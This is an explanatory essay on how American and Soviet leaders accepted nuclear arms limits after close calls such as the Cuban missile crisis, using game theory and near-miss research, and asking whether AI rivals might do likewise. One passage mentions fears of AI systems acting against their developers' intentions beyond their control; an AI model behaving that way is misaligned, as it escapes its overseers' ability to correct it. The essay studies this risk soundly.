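# How nuclear rivals accepted limits after close calls, and whether AI rivals could do the same

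## What race were the nuclear powers in, and what limits did they accept?

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up weapons, each largely in response to what the other has or may soon have. The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted from the late 1940s until about 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Britain, France, China and a few other states later acquired nuclear weapons too, but far fewer of them. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate that the United States built 53 percent of the roughly 125,000 warheads produced by 2013, and the Soviet Union and Russia built 44 percent.

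The two governments accepted several limits on the race while it was still going on. In 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, and joined Britain in signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1987 they signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles, and in 1991 START I, which cut their long-range nuclear forces. The 1963 agreements came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and the later treaties followed a war scare in 1983 and a wave of research on how nuclear war would affect the climate.

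### Weapons, tests and the threat of retaliation

A warhead is the explosive part of a nuclear bomb or missile. The first ones got their energy from splitting heavy atoms and had the force of thousands of tons of TNT. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which also fuses light atoms and can explode with the force of millions of tons, or megatons. The Soviet Union tested a partial version in 1953 and a full one in 1955.

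Much of the competition was over how to deliver these weapons, which in the 1950s mostly meant by bomber. The US Air Force took delivery of more than 2,000 B-47s alone, according to *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), a working paper from an American environmental group that tracked both arsenals. The first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead from one continent to another, went on alert in October 1959. By April 1967 the United States had a thousand newer Minuteman missiles in service. Both navies also put missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and so hard to destroy. From 1970 the United States began fitting single missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. Some versions of the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could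 carry up to ten warheads.

Each side exploded weapons to check new designs, and sometimes to impress the other. The United States carried out 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992, and the Soviet Union carried out 715 between 1949 and 1990. The largest, a Soviet explosion in October 1961, had a force of about 50 megatons. Tests above ground produced fallout, radioactive material that is thrown into the air and later settles on land and food, so these tests did harm even in peacetime and far from the test sites.

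Governments justified all this mainly by deterrence, which means threatening a response so damaging that an attack cannot be worth making. Between nuclear powers, the response was retaliation in kind. The threat was believable only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to carry it out, so readiness mattered a great deal. Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States kept about two-thirds of its operational long-range forces on alert during the Cold War, with missiles able to launch within minutes and bombers able to take off within about fifteen. The Soviet Union kept more than 80 percent of its ICBMs ready to fire within minutes, but it did not keep its bombers on alert and had only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines at sea at any time. High readiness made retaliation more certain, but it left leaders very little time to find out whether a warning of attack was real.

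Deterrence alone does not explain how large the arsenals became, since a few hundred warheads on cities would have ruined either country. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) points to three causes on the American side: rivalry between the branches of the armed forces, a belief that nuclear superiority would bring security, and a "hyperactive definition of deterrence". At one time, the American war plan assigned targets to more than 10,000 warheads. If Norris is right, part of the build-up had domestic causes, and the army, navy and air force would have competed for nuclear roles almost whatever Moscow did. An agreement with a rival does nothing about these pressures, so it may not be enough to restrain a race.

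### How the arsenals grew and shrank

The figures below come from a single yearly series by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reprinted in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The last column gives the two sides' combined total.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 374 |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 | 30,709 |
| 1967 | 31,233 | 8,339 | 39,572 |
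| 1986 | 24,401 | 45,000 | 69,401 |
| 1991 | 17,287 | 35,000 | 52,287 |

Up to 1962 the build-up was mostly American. The United States added more than 5,600 warheads in 1959 alone, more than the Soviet Union had in total at any time before 1964. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead in numbers during the build-up at six to ten years. The table supports this, since the Soviet total for 1962 is close to the American total for 1955.

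American growth then slowed sharply. In this series the US stockpile peaked at 32,040 warheads in 1966 and drifted down for most of the next two decades. The Soviet stockpile kept rising, by about 1,000 warheads a year in the mid-1960s and closer to 2,000 a year by the late 1970s, and it passed the American one in 1978. The combined total began to fall only after 1986. By warhead count, then, only the Soviet Union was expanding its arsenal in the arms race of the 1970s and early 1980s. But the United States kept replacing old weapons with better ones, which the count does not show.

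The table's warhead numbers are estimates, because exact totals have mostly been secret. They rest on public information, historical records and occasional leaks, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) gives the same caution about a current dataset of this kind. The American estimates can now be checked against official figures. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives 25,540 warheads for 1962, a peak of 31,255 in 1967, 23,317 for 1986 and 19,008 for 1991. The table's estimates are within a tenth of the official figure in each of these years, and almost identical to it in 1967.

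The Soviet column is much less certain. It rises by less than 2,000 a year in the early 1980s, jumps by almost 6,000 between 1985 and 1986, and then changes in round thousands, which looks more like a change in estimating method than a burst of production. The figure of 45,000 matches the peak that Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, gave after the Cold War. Counts also differ in whether they include retired warheads. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) lists 4,277 Soviet warheads awaiting dismantlement in 1986 and 5,394 in 1991, and warns of great uncertainty about the shorter-range weapons. The Soviet totals for the 1980s are probably accurate only to within several thousand. An error of that size would not change the sequence of a long Soviet rise, a peak in the mid-1980s and then a fall.

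Counting warheads also gives a small battlefield weapon the same weight as a bomb that could level a large city. According to government figures that Norris and Cochran reproduce, the total explosive power of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,500 megatons and had fallen to about 5,400 by 1986. Meanwhile, the danger to American territory rose steeply. Norris and Cochran count about 500 warheads in Soviet long-range forces in 1962, most of them on bombers, and more than 10,000 in 1986.

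### Limits in the middle of a race

Mid-race restraint is a limit that rivals accept while they are still competing. The term excludes limits agreed before a race starts, which are probably easier to accept. When the two sides agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, for instance, neither had to remove any. The term also excludes limits agreed after a race has ended, when the parties no longer see much to gain from the weapons they are giving up.

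Rivals can restrain themselves by improving communication, so that a misunderstanding is less likely to end in war. This leaves every weapon in place, and diplomats usually class it as a confidence-building measure. Rivals can also ban one activity, such as a kind of test, and compete as before in everything else. Cutting the forces they already have is the most demanding step, because a side that keeps its word while the other cheats may end up weaker than it began.

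| Date of agreement | Limit | Form | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Hotline | Better communication | Set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Ban on one activity | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | Cut in forces | Abolished both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres |
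| July 1991 | START I | Cut in forces | Held each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers |

Some of these labels fit better than others. The INF Treaty was a ban as well as a cut, since neither side could build or flight-test such missiles again, but its main effect was to make both sides destroy the ones they had. START I is a borderline case of mid-race restraint. Both governments were still modernizing their forces when they negotiated it, but the Soviet Union dissolved five months after they signed it, and the treaty did not take effect until 1994. The race was more clearly still under way in the mid-1980s. According to SIPRI's *Nuclear weapons*, a survey from a Swedish peace research institute, both governments were proposing sweeping reductions in 1986, the same year that the United States put its first MX missiles and B-1B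 bombers on alert and the Soviet Union was fielding the new SS-25 missile.

One of the other limits agreed between 1963 and 1987 shows how a race can continue despite an agreement. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ended in 1972 with a freeze on numbers of long-range missiles, when the United States had 1,710 and the Soviet Union 2,347, by the count of The Moscow Times. The freeze did not cover warheads, so both sides kept adding them to a fixed number of missiles. Norris and Cochran's total for Soviet long-range warheads, including those on bombers, rose from 2,550 in 1972 to about four times that in 1986. A cap of this kind is weaker than a cut, and its effect depends on what the two sides choose to count.

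The INF Treaty and START I required the two sides to eliminate missiles, launchers and bombers. But Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required anyone to destroy warheads, and have ignored shorter-range warheads and those in storage.

### The puzzle

The two governments agreed to limits even though each suspected that the other would cheat. The Soviet Union traditionally published almost nothing about its own forces, so the United States had no declared figures to check Soviet promises against. A common explanation for their agreement is fear. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, says that heavy nuclear testing and the Cuban missile crisis set off a worldwide debate, and that a period of diplomacy to reduce the risk of catastrophe followed.

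The dates fit this account well enough for 1963, but the warhead numbers are harder to reconcile with it. The two sides had about 33,700 warheads at the end of that year and more than twice as many by 1986. The Soviet Union, which had just been through the same crisis, increased its stockpile about tenfold over that period. If fear of nuclear war was enough to restrain the rivals, it is odd that they gave up open-air tests and nothing else of much military importance.

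A count of warheads seems to be the wrong measure of these limits. The hotline could not have reduced the arsenals, and no one designed it to. It succeeded if it made an accidental war a little less likely. Similarly, the test ban could keep fallout out of the air while weapons designers kept testing underground. But if so, the two sides accepted those limits partly because the limits left the race itself alone, which makes 1963 a weaker reason for hope.

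Warhead numbers can also fall without any agreement. The United States shrank its stockpile after 1966 though no treaty required it to. Estimates of the Soviet stockpile start to fall a year before the INF Treaty was ready to sign, but they are too rough to be sure of the timing. So neither a signed treaty nor a falling total is, by itself, good evidence that fear produced restraint. Judging that requires looking at what the leaders wanted before the close call, what they gave up afterwards, and why.

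The question has returned because American and Chinese developers are racing to build more capable AI, and some of the people involved fear a loss of control, meaning that AI systems would act against their developers' intentions and the developers could not stop them. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, a measure closer to the hotline than to any ban or cut. The nuclear cases may help show whether the two governments are likely to go further while they are still competing.

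## Why might a close call make rivals hold back, and why might it not?

A close call leaves both sides with the same weapons and the same quarrel. If it leads them to accept a limit, it probably does so by changing what their leaders believe or feel, or what their publics will tolerate. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a change in beliefs would be enough to make rivals hold back.

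### A worked example

Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers here are invented and represent how much a side values each outcome. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gains a lead and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both race, they spend heavily and end up about level, so each gets 2. Racing also carries some risk of a disaster that would subtract 100 from each side's score, whoever caused it. To keep things simple, there is no such risk if both hold back.

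At first, both sides put the chance of disaster at 0.5 percent if one of them races and 0.7 percent if both do. A disaster counts as a loss of 100, so these chances reduce the payoffs by 0.5 and 0.7. After a close call, both sides raise their estimates to 2 and 2.5 percent, and the expected losses rise to 2 and 2.5.

| This side | Its rival | Payoff without risk | Payoff before the close call | Payoff after the close call |
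|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Restrains | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Restrains | Races | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1.3 | −0.5 |

Before the close call, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A side that races gets 3.5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1.3 instead of 0.5 if its rival races. So both race and get 1.3 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promises alone don't help, because a side certain that its rival would hold back would still gain by racing.

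After the close call, restraint is better against a restrained rival (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), but racing is still better against a racing one (−0.5 instead of −1). The rivals are now in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to be restrained. Joint restraint has become stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it alone, but joint racing is stable for the same reason.

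Whether a side should hold back depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the average payoff is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, for restraint and 2*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), or 2.5*p* − 0.5, for racing. Restraint has the higher average payoff when *p* is above one third. After a milder scare that raised the estimates only to 1.2 and 1.7 percent, the rivals would still be in an assurance game, but each would have to put the chance of the other's restraint above about 71 percent before holding back.

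In this example the game changes once the risk from a single racer passes 1 percent, because the expected loss then exceeds the one point a lead is worth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result in 2025 for a race to build highly capable AI. They found that cooperation can be stable when the risk outweighs the advantage of going first. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers whether two rivals would let AI systems design their own successors, and finds that the choice is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game (also known as a stag hunt), depending on the risk. At an AI safety meeting that Conitzer attended in October 2026, some people called this choice a prisoner's dilemma and others said that was a mistake. On this analysis, they may have been disagreeing about how large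 the danger is.

Rivals might also give up an activity without a scare, because it has stopped looking useful. If racing alone were worth 3.4 instead of 4, even the original risk of 0.5 percent would reduce its value to 2.9, slightly less than that of joint restraint.

Rivals may also have nothing to negotiate about, because both are better off racing. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always chose the unsafe option would earn 68 points each if there were no risk of disaster, while two who always played safe would earn 59 each. Joint caution became the better outcome only when the risk of disaster accumulated over the race passed about 13 percent.

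That experiment's main finding, as its title indicates, was that falling behind drives unsafe choices. The worked example leaves this out because its two sides are equal. In 1962 the Soviet Union had roughly an eighth as many warheads as the United States, so it had much more to lose by stopping.

### Why both sides have to be afraid

Now suppose the close call frightens only one side. The other still believes the earlier, lower figures, so it races. If the frightened side realizes this, it races too, since −0.5 is better than −1. Both behave as they did before, but one now expects a worse result.

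Much the same happens if both rivals are frightened but neither knows that the other is. Each might think there is only a one-in-four chance that the other will hold back. That is below the threshold, so both would race even though both would rather stop. Better communication could be decisive here, whereas it would not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

But even a side that intends to race has a reason to promise restraint, because it gets 2 instead of −0.5 if its rival holds back. The rival therefore has a reason to discount the promise. Verification, meaning all the ways in which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, can make the promise believable and limit the damage if trusting it turns out to be a mistake. In the example, a side that restrains alone does 0.5 worse than if it had raced. If early detection halved that loss, the confidence it needed that its rival would hold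 back would fall from one third to one fifth.

Tan is more pessimistic, concluding that "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of ending humanity, will not slow a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do everything a human mind can) that is already under way. Tan argues that when a disaster would hurt both sides equally, the harm lowers the payoffs for racing and for waiting by the same amount, so it cancels out of the decision. In the worked example, if the chance of disaster were 2.5 percent whether one side raced or both did, racing would beat restraint by one point against a racing rival. The margin would still be one point if the chance were 25 percent.

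The arithmetic is right for a side that assumes its rival will race, but a close call that both sides live through might change that assumption. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but in the nuclear race the Soviet Union was behind the United States in warheads for almost thirty years and remained a great power throughout. The cancellation also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If the risks were 2 percent with one racer and 3.5 percent with two, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

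### What the payoffs leave out

Days of expecting a war probably change more than a leader's estimate of the risk. Dread may make leaders rule out some options altogether, whatever the possible gain. But the experience can make leaders less willing to hold back if they feel humiliated and resolve never again to bargain from weakness. Impatience may also weaken restraint. Tan cites a 2025 paper by Growiec and Prettner in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing that risk.

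Public pressure, such as protests or lost votes over a weapons programme, reduces what a government gains from a lead, even if its own estimate of the danger has not changed. The effect is probably stronger in a democracy, and it may depend on harm that people can see, such as fallout. Pressure on only one of the two governments would leave the other as keen to race as before.

A crisis can also give each side evidence about the other. A government that backs down and visibly loses prestige has shown that it is afraid too, which is harder to fake than a promise. In the worked example, this raises *p* without changing the estimated risk. It may be the main reason a crisis between two rivals could encourage more restraint than an accident that only one of them knows about. The letters that the American and Soviet leaders exchanged in 1962 are an obvious place to look for this kind of evidence.

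### Nuclear learning

The game describes a single choice, but a limit has to last for years. *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) suggests how a change in beliefs might last longer. Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that relations between Washington and Moscow, which scholars explained entirely in terms of power, also reflected what the two governments had learned from experience. He thought some of these lessons had gone into regimes, the sets of norms, rules and procedures that states come to follow on a particular issue.

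Nye distinguishes simple learning, in which a government finds a better means to the same end, from complex learning, in which it reconsiders its priorities. After a false alarm, a government might buy a better radar, which would be simple learning. Complex learning might lead it to conclude that its safety depends partly on the other side not expecting an attack, and that could make a limit attractive.

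Nye looks for learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of the forces kept for deterrence. He finds different degrees of learning in each. Regimes governed parts of the relationship, but no single regime governed all of it. This is consistent with rivals setting up a hotline to help control a crisis while they go on building missiles. Nye also argues that regimes shape learning as well as result from it. If so, a close call may only need to produce a modest first agreement, because rivals can learn more from the contacts that follow.

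Learning does not always favour restraint. Rivals can also learn from each other how to base missiles. Nye mentions that the US Air Force, after watching the Soviet Union keep its rail-mobile SS-24 missiles in garrisons, came to think that doing the same might be safe enough.

People in the same government can also draw opposite lessons. In a 1965 exchange that Nye quotes, less than three years after the missile crisis, a Soviet general named Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve political ends. A lieutenant colonel named Rybkin replied in effect that officers who ruled out victory in advance would lose the will to fight. A country's policy may depend as much on which officials hold power as on what the country has experienced.

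Explanations based on nuclear learning easily become circular. If the only evidence that a government learned something is that it later signed a treaty, learning cannot explain the treaty. Letters, minutes and speeches from before the signing are better evidence, but even they may show motives other than fear. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Nye cites, suggested that American caution about using nuclear weapons may have come more from officials' moral and public-relations concerns than from any real fear of escalation.

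### When a close call makes people bolder

Experiments suggest that a close call often makes people less worried, which is the opposite of what the argument so far assumes. Psychologists call an event a near-miss when it could have ended in disaster and chance helped to prevent it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager, and varied whether the manager's decisions ended in a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. The manager got similar ratings after a near-miss and a success, and significantly lower ratings after a failure.

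A second set of studies looked at what people do after a close call. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it when a severe sandstorm was likely. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on how such storms damaged the wheels, but in one experiment they told only some participants that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article for managers by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, puts the chance of catastrophic wheel failure when driving through a storm at 40 percent. It reports that about three-quarters of the people who knew of the earlier escapes chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others.

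Both groups knew the 40 percent figure, so the near-misses do not seem to have changed the odds anyone calculated. Dillon and Tinsley explain the result by separating statistical risk, which people calculate, from perceived risk, which they feel. The near-miss lowered perceived risk without necessarily lowering statistical risk. If leaders react the same way, a government could become more willing to run the risk after a close call, even if its official estimate of the danger stayed the same or rose.

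In a later experiment about hurricanes, specialists in risk and natural disasters, like members of the public, chose less insurance if they had been through a near-miss, and some bought none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. People who had escaped by chance before were also less willing to evacuate.

But a near-miss does not always make people more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People who see it as a disaster that did not happen take more risk, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can make them feel vulnerable, which offsets this. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) tested the difference using a hurricane. People who read about an earlier near-miss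 with no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about the past. A near-miss with a vivid bad consequence did not have that effect. General appetite for risk was the same in every group, but the harmless near-miss made people more optimistic, which partly explained their choices.

In these studies, individuals made fairly small decisions, often about made-up events. None of the participants had to bargain with a rival or had just spent a week in fear of nuclear war, so the studies are weak evidence of how a president would react to a major crisis. They are probably better evidence of how leaders react to the many incidents they only read about afterwards, such as a false alarm that ended within minutes.

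Leaders can also affect what their organizations notice. A study of NASA co-authored by Madsen found that people recognized more near-misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasized the project's importance (ScienceBlog, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*). In an arms race, people rarely doubt that the work is important, but speed usually competes with safety.

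Interpreting a close call differently is enough to keep rivals from accepting a limit. If one government thinks war almost happened and the other thinks its safeguards worked, only the first is afraid, and both keep racing.

### Luck mistaken for control

The American political scientist Scott Sagan made a related argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false warnings in the US nuclear forces. He found that the people who knew most about a mistake often had reasons to hide it, and that secrecy kept others from finding out. A narrow escape could then go into the official history as proof that the system was safe. This problem has more to do with incentives than psychology, so even a leader who judges risk well may get bad information.

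Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear weapons at Sciences Po in Paris, has extended the argument from organizations to political leaders and scholars. Saying that luck prevented a nuclear explosion means, roughly, that the controls in place do not explain the good outcome. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he writes that leaders have long admitted to such luck, but scholars have had no proper account of it. People may take survival as evidence of good management and become overconfident about the next crisis.

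Decades without a nuclear war are only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war were 2 percent a year, there would still be about a 45 percent chance of getting through forty years without one. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 96 percent. So forty years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely under the smaller risk, although the larger one is twenty times as great. Someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible should lean towards the smaller, but not by much.

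Not everyone who lives through a crisis feels vulnerable. The events of 1962 go by different names, and the European Leadership Network's *Remembering the Cuban missile crisis with humility* treats this as a warning against assuming that people everywhere felt the same danger. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, examines France as an especially clear case of overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons.

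However, in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, a student's study of nuclear luck and the 1983 war scare, Kalanyos finds that experiencing luck can make leaders more careful. One scare followed by arms reductions cannot show how often this happens. But the finding is compatible with the experiments, since leaders who recognize that they were lucky are treating the event as a disaster that almost happened.

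Even then, the effect may not last. Pelopidas considers overconfidence a pressing problem partly because the last member of the political elite to have witnessed the Cuban missile crisis has died. Later leaders know how the crisis ended but have no memory of being afraid during it. If fear does produce limits, it is most likely to do so while the people who felt it are still in office.

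## How close did the Cuban missile crisis come to nuclear war, and what did each side learn?

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly sent to Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. It ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles home and President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade the island. Several incidents could have turned the crisis into a nuclear war, but some became known only decades later. Only the dangers Kennedy and Khrushchev knew about can help explain the agreements they made in 1963.

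### The course of the crisis

In April 1961, Cuban exiles backed by the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. Khrushchev expected a second attempt. According to the historian Martin Sherwin's *One Step from Nuclear War* (2012), Khrushchev reasoned that the Americans would not dare to attack Cuba if even one or two missiles there might survive and reach New York. He also resented the American missiles near Soviet borders and wanted Americans to learn what living under such a threat was like.

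An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy heard about them two days later. He spent the next week in secret debate with a group of advisers known as the ExComm. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought the missiles did not change the military balance, but the group would not consider leaving them there. Most members at first favoured some kind of attack. Kennedy decided on a naval blockade and announced it on television on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

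On 26 October Khrushchev suggested privately that Soviet forces would have no reason to stay in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the first proposal and secretly sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within months. On 28 October Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he was withdrawing his missiles from Cuba. The two sides then argued for three weeks about Soviet bombers there. Kennedy lifted the blockade after Khrushchev assured him that the bombers would be gone within a month, as Kennedy confirmed in his message of 21 November. The two governments never formalized the bargain, according to a later White House memorandum published by the State Department.

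### The most dangerous day

On Saturday 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. The ExComm assumed that Moscow had given the order, but the local commander had acted without authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the American armed forces, urged Kennedy to bomb the missile site, and he refused. That night, according to Soviet ambassador Dobrynin's cable to his Foreign Ministry (1962), Kennedy's brother told him that the military wanted to arm reconnaissance planes and return fire, and that the government would have to agree. Khrushchev had assured Kennedy in a public letter that same day that no one could use the missiles by accident because Soviet officers controlled them, but the unauthorized attack on the U-2 undermined that assurance.

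Another U-2 strayed over the far east of Siberia a few hours later. Kennedy explained that it had been collecting air samples near the North Pole to study Soviet nuclear tests, and that the pilot had made a navigational error on the way home. In his letter of 28 October 1962, Khrushchev asked whether Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber when everything was at combat readiness.

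The American government did not fully control its own side either. Sherwin describes how the general in charge of the nuclear bombers and missiles raised their alert to one level short of war and broadcast the order uncoded, without telling the president. An air base in California test-fired a missile without first contacting the Pentagon. On 26 October, officials learned that the CIA had sent three teams of agents towards Cuba on its own initiative, and called the teams back.

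The best-known incident of the crisis involved Soviet submarines. Four had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. Their captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington that collects declassified documents. On 24 October the US Navy specified that four or five small explosive charges would be the signal ordering submarines to surface, and the State Department passed the details to Moscow. The captains say the details never reached them.

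American destroyers found one of the submarines, B-59, on 27 October and dropped practice charges to force it to surface. In Sherwin's account, Captain Valentin Savitsky believed he was under attack, loaded the nuclear torpedo and came within seconds of firing it.

The National Security Archive (2022) gives a different version, in which the danger came after B-59 surfaced that night to charge its batteries. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and met searchlights, low-flying aircraft and bursts of cannon fire. Ryurik Ketov, who captained another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment on the narrow stairway slowed Savitsky's way down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling, called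 Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Neither Ketov nor the three members of B-59's crew who also reported the order had been on the tower. Arkhipov had been, but in his only public account, in 1997, he said only that a shocked and blinded commander could have dived and then used his weapons. He did not mention any order or his own part. He was also angry that the story had come out and considered its release a plot to defame the Soviet military, so he had a reason to play it down. Savitsky had died by then. The evidence suggests that a frightened captain probably did call for the torpedo, but that several steps still lay between his order and a launch. This is a weaker claim than the one the Archive's director made in 2002, when the Lawrence Journal-World reported him saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

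American leaders also did not know how strong the Soviet force on land was. By Sherwin's count, it had about 80 short-range cruise missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and several dozen Luna rockets for use against landing troops. Some of the cruise missiles were within fifteen miles of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). McNamara had told Kennedy there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet "technicians" on the island, when there were about 43,000 troops. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) recounts that the warheads arrived on 4 October and left on 1 December, and that American intelligence never detected them. So when the Joint Chiefs recommended an attack on Cuba, they did not know that the defenders could respond with nuclear weapons. It is uncertain whether the defenders would have done so, and one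 Soviet commander there, Beloborodov, said that using them would have been "the beginning of the end".

### What the two leaders knew

| Danger | Kennedy in late 1962 | Khrushchev in late 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| U-2 shot down over Cuba | Knew, but thought Moscow had ordered it | Knew, and knew that he had not ordered it |
| U-2 over Siberia | Knew | Knew |
| Castro's call for a nuclear first strike if the Americans invaded | Did not know | Knew |
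| Nuclear warheads for battlefield use in Cuba | Did not know they were there | Knew |
| Savitsky's reported order on B-59 | Did not know | Probably did not know |

Khrushchev had more reason to be afraid than Kennedy. He knew that an invasion of Cuba might lead to the use of nuclear weapons within hours, that one of his officers had fired without permission, and that his ally Castro was urging him to strike first if the Americans landed. Sherwin thinks the shooting and Castro's letter convinced Khrushchev that he was losing control of events in Cuba, and that this is why he ended the crisis so abruptly.

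Kennedy had less information, but his fear was strong. During the crisis he told his press secretary that 200 million people would die if he made a mistake. He had watched most of his advisers lean towards war at the start and seen two spy planes cause serious incidents on the same day.

The B-59 incident probably did not influence Kennedy or Khrushchev. The submarine commanders left it out of the report they drafted in December 1962 for the leadership in Moscow, and the public did not hear of it until the 1990s. It is evidence of how dangerous the crisis was, but it cannot explain why the two governments signed agreements in 1963.

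### How slowly the messages travelled

A messenger brought Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy had to translate it and send it in sections. The first section reached the State Department at 6 p.m. Washington time and the last at 9 p.m., more than eleven hours after the embassy received the letter.

That was much of the time available. The next day, Robert Kennedy talked of an air attack on the following Monday or Tuesday.

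The delay also made Soviet intentions harder to read. Khrushchev sent his second letter, with the new demand about Turkey, about a day after the first. But he had Radio Moscow broadcast it, so it began to reach the ExComm at around 10 a.m. on Saturday, only thirteen hours after the end of the first letter arrived. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wondered whether hard-liners in Moscow had published their own terms to undercut Khrushchev's private offer. The advisers had to work out which letter to answer.

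Broadcasting was fast, but the two sides lost their privacy. Kennedy complained that he could no longer raise the Jupiters quietly with the Turkish government now that the demand was public. He regarded the missiles as obsolete and had asked some days earlier about removing them.

Both leaders came to rely on public channels. Kennedy gave his reply of 27 October 1962 to the press as well as to the Soviet embassy. Khrushchev announced his withdrawal on the radio the next day, and soon afterwards told a visiting diplomat that he had used the radio because he needed to act very quickly. Kennedy answered the broadcast before the official text reached him. Within eight months the two governments had agreed to install a hotline.

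### What each man said he had concluded

Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 26 October was long and emotional. He wrote that he had taken part in two wars, and that a war ends only when it has "rolled through cities and villages". He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that he and Kennedy were pulling tighter from both ends, and warned that if they went on, neither would have the strength to untie it. He also wrote that Kennedy seemed to feel some anxiety about the fate of the world. A letter like this could persuade a leader that his rival is afraid too.

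On 28 October 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they should make sure no other conflict arose that could lead to a nuclear catastrophe, and offered to continue discussing disarmament. Kennedy replied the same day that events had been approaching a point where they "could have become unmanageable". He hoped the two countries could make real progress on disarmament "as we step back from danger", and gave priority to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and banning nuclear tests.

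Khrushchev also sent a private letter that day. He noted Robert Kennedy's estimate that removing the Jupiters would take four to five months, and warned that the crisis "may repeat again" unless the two governments dealt with their most explosive disputes. He wanted to let passions cool before they began, but thought waiting too long would be dangerous.

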